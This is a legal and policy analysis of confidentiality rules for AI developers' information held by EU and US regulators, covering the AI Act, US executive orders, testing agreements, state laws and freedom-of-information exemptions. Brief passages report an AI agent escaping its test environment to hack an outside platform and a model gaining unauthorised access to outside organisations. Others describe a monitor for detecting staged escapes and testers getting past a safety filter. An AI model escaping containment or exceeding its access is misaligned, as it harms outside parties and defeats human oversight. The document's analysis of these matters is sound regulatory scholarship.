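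The regulation does not settle whether the Commission may take away a copy of the weights. This matters more to the provider than almost anything else in Article 2, because a copy in Brussels would give thieves a second target. The Commission can choose to work only on the provider's servers, but the regulation does not require it to.

### Switching off the provider's logs

Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model. The Commission's stated reason is the "integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation process".

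Logs could spoil a test. If evaluators ask a model 500 questions about making a nerve agent, a provider that records them could train the model to refuse those questions and leave it just as willing to answer others. The provider could also recognise the evaluators' account and give it a more cautious version of the model. Even without cheating, the provider would learn what the Commission suspects and could prepare its defence before the Commission had gathered its evidence.

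Providers have a good reason to want logs, however. Security staff use them to notice when an account starts copying files its user doesn't need. Without logs, the provider might not see the theft if an intelligence service stole an evaluator's password, and the service would have a strong incentive to target the one account that nobody at the company can watch. After a leak, the provider would also struggle to show whether the file came from its own staff or the Commission's. The OPCW, by contrast, logs every reader of its confidential files.

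The two concerns are easier to reconcile than they look, because the evaluators' questions take up far less data than the weights. A test of 10,000 questions and answers, each pair about 2,000 words long, is roughly 120 megabytes of text. A trillion-parameter model's two terabytes of weights are more than 16,000 times that size. A meter that recorded only the volume of data leaving the servers would reveal an attempt to copy the weights without revealing anything about the questions to the provider. It would not help protect a training method short enough to fit on one page.

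The Commission may demand the shutdown only to the extent necessary, which gives a provider grounds to propose such a meter. Another option is to encrypt a full log and let a third party hold the key until someone suspects a leak. The regulation permits both arrangements but doesn't require either, and it doesn't require the Commission to keep its own log in place of the provider's. An explicit duty to keep one would be an easy improvement, since the Commission could do so without showing the provider any of its questions.

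### What outside experts must promise

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 3 of the implementing regulation requires each expert to declare their interests and to remain independent of providers throughout the appointment. In assessing independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the Commission would have few candidates, because many people who can test advanced models have worked for the companies that make them.

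Experts must commit to keeping the information confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before it appoints them. They are subject to Article 339 of the treaty, as officials are, and to the rules in Article 78 on limiting, securing and deleting the data they collect. The Commission may end the appointment of an expert who fails to protect business secrets.

A provider may submit reasoned observations about an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert on the basis of these observations only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. By contrast, a state facing chemical inspections can refuse a proposed inspector in advance. An AI company with the same right could reject the most capable testers one by one, so the EU rule is probably better for enforcement, but it leaves a provider little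 recourse against an expert it merely distrusts.

Article 3 sets no waiting period after the work ends, so an expert who has studied a provider's weights and code could join a competitor the following month. The duty of secrecy would still apply, but a breach would be as hard to prove as one by a former treaty inspector.

### How a company defends a secret in the file

After an investigation, the Commission may open formal proceedings that can end in a fine. It must then let the accused provider see the evidence, which may contain another company's secrets. Articles 8 and 9 of the implementing regulation deal with this conflict.

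Under Article 9, the Commission may ask whoever supplied a document to identify the parts they consider secret. It may set a deadline for them to justify each claim, provide a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If they do not respond, it may assume the document contains no secrets. A company that volunteers a document for the proceedings agrees that the Commission may give access to it under Article 8, which could lead some companies to wait for a formal request instead of volunteering documents.

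The Commission can reject a company's confidentiality claim because the information is not secret, or because there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. It must then warn the company, which has a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision that sets a date for the disclosure, at least one week after it notifies the company of the decision.

Article 8 determines who may see the file once the Commission has sent the accused provider its preliminary findings.

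| Reader | What they may see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The accused provider's own staff | The documents mentioned in the findings, with secrets redacted | They may use the documents only in these or related proceedings |
| Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts | All documents in the file, without redactions, unless exceptional harm would result | They may not work for the accused provider or share what they read with anyone who has not signed the terms |
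| No one outside the authorities | Confidential information, internal documents and letters of the Commission and other authorities | The Commission may still disclose what it needs to prove an infringement |

In a hypothetical case, the Commission accuses a provider called Alder of failing to assess the risk that its AI agent could escape from a test environment. The Commission argues that Alder could have done more, citing a 12-page report by a rival, Birch, about a monitor that detects such escapes. According to the report, the monitor caught 19 of 20 staged attempts.

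Birch marks the entire report as secret, and the Commission asks for reasons. Birch explains that six pages describe how the monitor works, which a competitor could copy. It gives no reason for the other six, so the Commission may treat those as open. The 19-out-of-20 result is on one of the pages that Birch has justified, but the Commission decides that Alder needs to see it because the accusation depends on it. Birch has a week to object and does so on the last day. The Commission issues its decision at once. Birch still has another week, which is long enough to ask an EU court to suspend the disclosure but not to prepare much of a case.

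Alder's staff then receive the report with most of the six pages blacked out. An outside engineer working for Alder reads the full version at the Commission's premises and notices that the monitor relies on a design feature that Alder's model lacks. The engineer can use this in Alder's defence but cannot tell Alder's staff what the feature is or ask them whether they could have added it. Within a week of receiving access, the engineer may request a less sensitive version for Alder or ask the Commission to admit another outside specialist. The Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases, when they are indispensable to the defence. Alder has at least 21 days to submit its written reply.

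This arrangement protects Birch well, but Alder's best engineers cannot examine part of the evidence against their company. A recital in the regulation requires the Commission to weigh, for each document, the need for disclosure against the harm it would cause. The balance seems right here, because Alder learns the result it has to answer while Birch keeps its method secret.

Outside advisers also face a rule that does not apply to evaluators. If an adviser takes a job with the accused provider or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, both the adviser and the accused provider must tell the Commission. The adviser must also confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. A lawyer who has read a report about a model is therefore monitored more closely after the case than an evaluator who has studied its weights. The Commission could correct this by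 adding the same duty to the evaluators' terms of appointment.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that they had gone to more than 30 providers, as TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

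Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules on AI systems, a company need not answer a "simple request", although any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so, so a provider would be unwise to assume from the title that it need not answer.

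The first requests came weeks after two security incidents at AI developers. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson declared the Act "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

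In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. Virkkunen said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

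The Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This suggests that it has not yet demanded evaluation access from either company, and that neither has had to switch off its logs. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. If proceedings do open, they could be the first real use of the rules on secrecy claims and access to the file.

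The providers' replies are sensitive even if they contain no model weights. An honest answer about security describes a developer's defences and perhaps their weaknesses. Even if only some of the 30 or more providers have given such answers, the AI Office already holds a collection that would interest a foreign intelligence service more than any single company's file. The cybersecurity duty in Article 78 therefore matters now, before the Commission asks to see a model.

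### Disclosure to authorities instead of the public

The idea that a regulator should see more than the public is older than the AI Act. Margoni and King trace it to Frank Pasquale, who proposed "qualified transparency" for internet companies in 2010, and to Keller and Aplin, who developed "targeted transparency" for AI in 2024. Margoni and King find the same approach in Article 53 of the Act. Regulators can obtain a provider's technical documentation, companies that build on the model receive what they need to use it lawfully, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

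Margoni and King support this division but do not want companies to decide for themselves what counts as secret. Under their model of "authority-mediated trade secrecy", the company has to justify its claim, an authority decides, and a court can review the recorded reasons. They draw on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a 2025 judgment of the EU Court of Justice about a person who wanted to know how a company had assessed their credit. The Court ruled that the company could not withhold this information simply by citing trade secrecy, and that an authority or court had to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation case by case. The judgment concerns data protection law, but Margoni and King argue its reasoning should extend to AI.

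Gauci relies on the same judgment but is more critical of the Act. In July 2025, Gauci argued that Article 78 lets companies delay regulators with unproven secrecy claims and provides no procedure for resolving disputes. Gauci proposed giving companies 30 days to justify a claim and having officials examine sensitive algorithms in secure facilities.

The text of Article 78 gives little support to the first part of that criticism. The article restricts what authorities may request and what they may do with it, but it gives a provider no right to withhold information that an authority has properly requested. Gauci quotes a clause on not hindering enforcement that does not appear in the enacted article. The complaint about missing procedures was fairer when it was made, but the implementing regulation has since addressed part of it. A company must now justify its confidentiality claims on demand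 and may lose them if it does not respond, although the Commission sets the deadline case by case. The regulation still does not require a secure facility for examining weights or code.

The new procedure also differs from the one in the credit case, where an authority with no stake in the outcome would weigh the claims of two private parties. Under Article 9, the Commission decides whether a document is secret when it may want to use that document to win its own case. A court can review the decision, but a company may have only a week to apply before the information is disclosed. An independent official who ruled on contested documents, as the hearing officer does in EU competition cases, would bring the procedure closer to what Margoni and King have in mind.

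Disclosure to authorities alone cannot serve every purpose of the Act. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on their books cannot find out from a file that only the AI Office can read. Margoni and King argue that the Commission's template for the public summary leaves too much to the provider's discretion and may not identify individual datasets. Their argument is persuasive for training data, where outsiders have rights to enforce, but it does not apply to weights, because a copyright holder can use a list of sources without running the model.

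## How US authorities receive and protect AI developers' information

Unlike the EU AI Act, US federal law does not require developers to give a regulator access to their models. Developers give federal agencies access under voluntary agreements and send reports to state governments under laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since 2025. The promises to keep this information secret come from an executive order, testing agreements, an old criminal statute and the state laws. These promises differ most in what a company could enforce if the government decided to disclose the company's secrets.

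### The promise in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer that takes part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", early users whom the developer and the government choose together.

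This access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which cover most of a developer's likely concerns. The limits on use may matter most, because the NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones. Under a strict limit, the agency could test a model that is good at finding software flaws but could not use it for its own operations, while a looser limit might allow both.

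The order leaves the framework to define "appropriate", and the administration has kept the framework secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August (Center for American Progress, 2026, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). It had not released the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed who may read it as an open question. In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray had advised developers to scrutinise the confidentiality terms before opting in, because the details were still negotiable.

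The order also does not specify whether "access" means a connection to the developer's servers or a copy of the weights. It does not require agencies to delete anything when the 30 days end, whereas Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it. It sets no secrecy rules for the trusted partners, who may include a developer's customers or competitors.

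A developer may also learn little about its own model's results. The benchmarking process is classified, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Classification would protect the results well against leaks, since espionage laws carry much longer prison terms than ordinary secrecy laws. But it would also let the government withhold a finding about a dangerous flaw from the company best placed to fix it.

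Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its staff. Most executive orders contain such a clause. A developer whose secrets leaked could therefore not sue on the basis of the order, however careless the agency had been. A president can also revoke an order at any time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025.

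The same analysis warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and performance in staged attacks.

Developers may have limited power to insist on better terms. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but ten days after it was issued, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Even if that overstates the case, a company that fears losing permission to sell its product has little leverage to negotiate a nondisclosure clause.

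### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under separate agreements. It was called the AI Safety Institute when it began working with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continue under "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), which the parties renegotiated to fit the new administration's AI policy.

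The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after public release. Developers may hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Evaluators can learn more from such a version, but it is more useful to a thief because it would answer questions about weapons or hacking that the public product refuses.

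As Axios described it, the Commerce Department's announcement covered the purpose and timing of the tests but no confidentiality terms. An agreement's legal form matters as much as its terms. A memorandum of understanding often records only what two parties intend to do. A court will enforce it against the federal government only if it has the elements of a contract, including an exchange of obligations, an intention to be bound and an official with authority to bind the government. A developer with a signed promise of secrecy might therefore be unable to enforce it.

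Federal laboratories can offer firmer protection through a cooperative research and development agreement. Federal technology-transfer law forbids the government to disclose trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtains from a private partner under such an agreement, and officials cannot waive this ban. Such an agreement would suit model testing well if it also covered what evaluators learn by running the model, since those results are partly the government's own work.

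### The Trade Secrets Act and its limits

Whatever an agreement contains, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose certain company information they learn on the job, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The Act covers trade secrets and information about a company's processes, operations, style of work, equipment and finances. Model weights, training details and most compute data would be covered.

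An offender who leaks an AI developer's weights faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $100,000 in most cases, and dismissal. The maximum sentence for leaking company data from a chemical weapons inspection is five years.

The Act also doesn't name the employees of ordinary contractors, who are among the people most likely to see a model because agencies often hire contractors for technical testing. It applies to a person "being" an officer or employee, so it probably doesn't cover an evaluator who leaves the government and then reveals a training method to a new employer. An agreement with the developer could fill both gaps by requiring every evaluator to sign a personal promise of confidentiality that still binds them after they leave the job.

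The Act's largest gap is its exception for disclosures "authorized by law", which covers any disclosure that another statute permits. The Supreme Court considered the limits of this exception in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), after Chrysler tried to stop a defence agency from releasing reports about the company's workforce. The Court held that a regulation can authorise disclosure only if the agency issued it properly and Congress gave the agency power to make it. It found that the rules in this case, which carried out an executive order, lacked the necessary basis in a statute.

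This ruling helps AI developers because it prevents an agency from escaping the Trade Secrets Act just by announcing a policy of openness. But the Court also held that companies cannot sue under the Act. Only prosecutors can enforce it, and they work for the same government that disclosed the secret. A company can instead use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to federal agencies, to ask a court to review an agency's decision and block a disclosure that the Trade Secrets Act forbids. This works when an agency announces a plan to publish a document, but it does little against a leak or a quiet transfer to another agency.

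### Chips, data centres and electricity

Compute data reaches federal agencies by several routes, and its protection depends on which law an agency uses to collect it.

A company that applies for a licence to export advanced chips may have to disclose its customers, the number of chips and their intended use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold this information from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing it would be in the national interest. The department must still give it to the relevant congressional committees on request. A developer that buys American chips for an American data centre usually has no reason to apply for an export licence, so the rule usually doesn't protect information about those chips.

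The Defense Production Act could cover domestic data centres, because it allows the government to survey industries that matter to national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using this power to require regular reports from companies that planned very large training runs or owned very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal before the department had finalised the rule. Under the Act, a company can protect its answers by requesting confidential treatment. The government may then disclose them only if the President determines that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces up to a year in prison. The survey power will lapse unless Congress keeps renewing it.

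Energy surveys can indirectly reveal a company's computing capacity. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a data centre with a reported load of 150 megawatts holds roughly 100,000 chips. The Energy Information Administration, which collects national energy statistics, must give company-level data from many of its surveys to other federal agencies that request it for official use. A figure collected to help forecast electricity demand could therefore reach an agency that enforces export controls.

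The strongest protection applies when an agency promises to use a company's answers for statistical purposes only. Under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, the agency may not use or disclose identifiable answers for any other purpose without the company's informed consent. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, and it also applies to contractors who work as the agency's agents. Regulators therefore cannot use the data to check whether a particular company follows the rules. An AI inspectorate would need to do that, so it could copy the law's penalties but not its limits on use.

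US agencies may soon receive more compute data through voluntary cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with companies on data centre security, which could include sharing information and joint testing. If a company voluntarily shared plans of a site's defences, the secrecy rules for export licences and industrial surveys would not automatically cover them, because those rules protect only information that agencies collect under the same laws.

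### What California lets developers withhold

The state laws require less from developers than the federal agencies do. They require developers to publish documents and submit confidential summaries, but give no regulator a general power to run a developer's model. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

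These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. They may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

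*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that invents an efficient safety test, which competitors could copy once they knew its basic idea. Under the state bills then in draft, the developer could have redacted the entire test, leaving the public no way to judge it. Hattingh wanted states to create a procedure for contesting redactions and to bar trade secret claims over information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk. The redaction rules in the three laws include neither proposal.

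California has some means to challenge excessive redactions. SB 53 permits only "necessary" redactions, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that publishes a noncompliant document. In such a lawsuit, the state could demand the unredacted version. But the law gives officials no express right to see it beforehand, so the Attorney General would have to suspect that a redaction was excessive without knowing what it concealed.

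This weakens the approach that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see as central to SB 53, in which California trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify*, their Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, says that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the published frameworks should be. It also calls for the government to receive sufficient information on serious incidents. More detailed frameworks would mean more material to redact, so the state will need a way to inspect what developers leave out.

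SB 53 provides a separate channel for reporting information confidentially. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. Developers submit both kinds of report through a secure portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

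The summaries of internal use are probably the more valuable to a competitor, because they may describe what an unreleased model can do. The office must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The office and the Attorney General may send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not list the internal-use summaries among the documents they may share. A developer could argue that this omission forbids sharing the summaries, although the law does not explicitly ban it.

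Experts also move between regulators and developers. After working on the Carnegie report, one author joined the Office of Emergency Services and another joined Anthropic. SB 53 does not require officials who have read one developer's summaries to wait before taking a job with another developer.

### How New York and Illinois differ

The final version of New York's RAISE Act became law on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Like California's law, both rely on transparency and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. New York and Illinois copied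 California's rule on redactions almost word for word, including the requirement that developers keep the unredacted text for five years. But the laws differ in how officials must handle confidential reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
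| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protection of internal-use reports | All necessary precautions; staff with a specific need to know | All reasonable precautions; authorised staff | All necessary precautions; staff with a specific need to know |
| Trade secret risk before onward sharing | Officials must strongly consider it | Officials may consider it | Officials must strongly consider it |
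| Express right to see unredacted documents | None | None | Outside auditor |

New York protects developers' information least. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the office send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies at its discretion. The office may consider the risk to trade secrets when it does so, but it doesn't have to. The law exempts these documents from public-records requests, though the exemption for internal-use summaries cites the wrong section. The office can also adopt rules that require further reports, so a developer cannot tell from the statute alone how much it will have to disclose.

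The short deadlines in New York and Illinois create a further risk. Three days after learning of an incident, a developer may not yet understand it, and may report technical detail that it would later recognise as sensitive. If all three laws applied to one incident, four state offices would receive a report, and each could pass it on.

From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read it on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. Chemical inspectors read process diagrams under similar conditions.

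The state receives only a redacted copy of the audit report, so the auditor, a private firm paid by the developer, will know more than the Attorney General. This keeps secrets out of government files, which could be breached, but makes the state depend on the auditor's judgement. The law bars financial interests between auditor and developer and forbids payment that depends on the result. It does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year.

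Federal agreements can also limit what California learns. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI found a serious flaw in a model and its contract with the developer barred disclosure, the developer might have to leave the finding out of its report to the state, even though the state has its own reasons to see it.

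### What a company could enforce

Suppose a developer lends CAISI an unreleased model without its safeguards. The agency promises to keep the results confidential. A year later, new officials decide to publish them in full, including a description of how the model's monitoring system works.

If the promise came only from an executive order, the developer could not enforce it. It could ask the officials to reconsider, or threaten to withhold its next model. That threat gives the developer some leverage because voluntary testing depends on developers taking part, but it gives less when the government can restrict the sale of a model by other means.

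A binding contract would give the developer a claim for breach, but courts rarely order the federal government to perform a contract, so the developer would normally receive only compensation, after the secret was out. A company is better protected against a private auditor, because a court can order the auditor to stay silent. This difference may become important if developers follow up on the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plan focuses on independent audits and internal controls.

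A statute offers a developer the best chance of stopping officials from publishing its information. The developer could ask a court to find that the Trade Secrets Act forbids the publication and to block it. Officials cannot waive a statutory ban, and repealing one takes a vote in the legislature, which gives companies time to object. But the developer has to learn of the planned publication first. Executive Order 14409 and the confidentiality clauses of the three state laws do not require officials to warn it, whereas the American law on chemical inspections usually requires them to give a company 30 days' notice of a national-interest disclosure. Where a statute has a national-interest exception, as the export-control law does, officials can also decide to disclose information they had kept confidential, without any change in the law.

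State laws are harder for a company to enforce than their firm wording suggests. The New York Act expressly creates no private right to sue over violations. A developer could still ask a state court to order officials to carry out a mandatory duty, such as California's duty to restrict access to internal-use summaries. But it would have little to enforce in New York's rule on onward sharing, because that rule leaves the decision to the office.

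Congress can also withdraw a promise of confidentiality by changing the law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a statute that allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to disclose data on pesticides. As Hattingh explains, the result depended on whether Monsanto had a reasonable expectation of secrecy when it submitted each set of data. Disclosure would take the company's property, and the government would owe compensation, if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law explicitly promised confidentiality, but not if it had done so after Congress withdrew the promise. The Court also held that the Trade Secrets Act alone does not guarantee confidentiality to companies that submit data.

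Lower courts have sometimes been more generous to companies. In 2002 a federal appeals court found that Philip Morris could expect its cigarette ingredients to stay secret because of a long legal tradition, even without an explicit promise. AI developers can't rely on such a tradition because government testing of their models is only a few years old. Before handing over a model, a developer should therefore get an explicit promise from an official with authority to make it. The promise should be in a contract that limits how the government may use the model, requires notice before any disclosure and sets a date for deletion.

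## What the public may see: freedom-of-information exemptions and published findings

Freedom-of-information laws make government records open to the public unless an exemption applies. Officials who keep a company's secrets from its competitors may therefore still have to respond to a member of the public who requests the same file. The exemptions largely determine what outsiders can learn from a government about a dangerous model it has tested.

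### From a request to a lawsuit

Suppose a developer called Cedar gives CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a safety report on a new model. A journalist then requests the report under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which does not require a reason. The agency has 20 working days to decide, or 30 in unusual circumstances, but many agencies take far longer.

The agency must notify Cedar before releasing anything that may be confidential and give it a reasonable time to object. President Reagan ordered agencies to do this in Executive Order 12600 (1987), and the Commerce Department has written the procedure into its own rules. Cedar has to explain which passages are confidential and why, but the agency decides. If the agency overrules Cedar, it must give reasons and a release date, so that Cedar has time to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. If it sides with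 Cedar, the journalist can appeal within the department and then go to court.

A journalist who sues for a record's release has an easier case than a company that sues to block it. When the journalist sues, the agency must justify everything it withholds, normally in a list called a Vaughn index, which describes each record and names the exemption that applies. The judge decides the matter afresh and may read the record in private. When a company sues, the judge generally asks only whether the agency acted reasonably on the evidence it had, so a company that sent the agency a vague objection can rarely fix it later. In either case, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secrets, so it cannot withhold a whole 50-page report because one paragraph is sensitive.

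### How American courts define "confidential"

Exemption 4 of FOIA protects trade secrets. It also protects "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the federal government. Congress did not define "confidential", and the courts have changed their reading of it twice.

In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a conservation group wanted the financial records of companies that ran businesses in national parks. The federal appeals court in Washington held that information was confidential if its release was likely either to impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in future or to substantially harm the company's competitive position. The court later added that embarrassment and unhappy customers did not count as competitive harm.

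The same court made an exception for volunteered information in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). A nuclear industry body had given the regulator safety reports on power plants on the condition that the regulator keep them private. The court ruled that volunteered information is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. Cedar's report closely resembles those reports, and this test would have protected most of it.

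In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court replaced the competitive-harm test. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money each shop received from food stamps. The Court found that the statute did not require proof of substantial competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The government had given the shops such an assurance, so the Court did not decide whether one is always necessary.

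A written promise of secrecy would therefore strengthen Cedar's case. An agency can also use the ruling to inform the public, because a developer will struggle to call a model's scores confidential if the testing agreement says CAISI will publish them.

Under a law Congress passed in 2016, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), which concerned records on a muscular dystrophy drug, a federal appeals court in New York held that the interest Exemption 4 protects is the company's commercial one. The 2016 law therefore brings back part of the harm test that the Supreme Court removed. An agency can try to avoid that test by arguing that the Trade Secrets Act prohibits release. If courts accepted that argument, the 2016 law would do little to help people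 who request company information.

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute specifically protects, as the laws on chemical inspections and export licences do. The statute must either leave officials no discretion over withholding or set particular criteria for it, and a statute passed since late 2009 must also cite Exemption 3. An executive order cannot create such an exemption, so the confidentiality terms in Executive Order 14409 do not protect a developer's file by themselves. A separate statute protects information about the National Security Agency's activities, so the public will probably learn less from a test that the NSA runs than from the same test at CAISI.

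### One safety report, line by line

Suppose Cedar volunteered its report under a written promise of confidentiality, and no one has classified it. The table applies each test to five lines from Cedar and one note that CAISI's staff added.

| Line in the file | *National Parks* | *Critical Mass* | *Argus Leader* and foreseeable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model went on sale on 3 March | Release | Release | Release |
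| Without safeguards, it answered 31 of 50 questions about nerve agents correctly | Uncertain | Withhold, unless Cedar usually publishes such scores | Withhold only if Cedar keeps such scores private and release would harm its business |
| The safety filter blocks an answer when a certain internal signal passes 0.7 | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Training took 60,000 chips and 80 days | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
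| Managers refused the safety team's request for a two-week delay | Probably release | Withhold | Uncertain |
| CAISI's testers got past the filter in four hours | Release | Release | Release |

The line on training is commercially sensitive because a rival could estimate Cedar's costs from it. The run took about 115 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $230 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Exemption 4 protects Cedar's business, not public safety. If officials want to withhold the score on nerve agents because they think it would help a terrorist, they need a different ground, such as Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information on national defence and foreign policy.

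The public might most want to know about the refused delay. Disclosing it would embarrass Cedar without helping a competitor, so the agency would now struggle to show commercial harm. The agency might argue that developers would stop volunteering candid reports, but that argument fitted the first half of the *National Parks* test better than it fits the ruling in *Seife*.

Exemption 4 does not cover CAISI's note because the agency produced the finding itself, rather than obtaining it from Cedar. The exemption would apply if the note revealed how the filter works. Federal law also lets a laboratory protect results of this kind for up to five years under a cooperative research agreement.

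### Where the public interest can override secrecy

In the United States, once Exemption 4 applies and disclosure would foreseeably cause harm, Cedar's information stays secret however much the public needs it. A judge does not weigh the danger of Cedar's model against the company's interest in secrecy. British and EU law allow judges to weigh the two, but not for every kind of secret.

Two sections of Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 matter most. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to prejudice someone's commercial interests. An authority must still release it unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Section 41 covers information obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence over which the other party could sue. The Act calls this exemption absolute, but officials still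 have to consider the public interest, because it can make a breach of confidence lawful. Under section 41, the case for disclosure has to be strong enough to justify breaching a confidence, whereas section 43 requires release even when the interests are evenly balanced.

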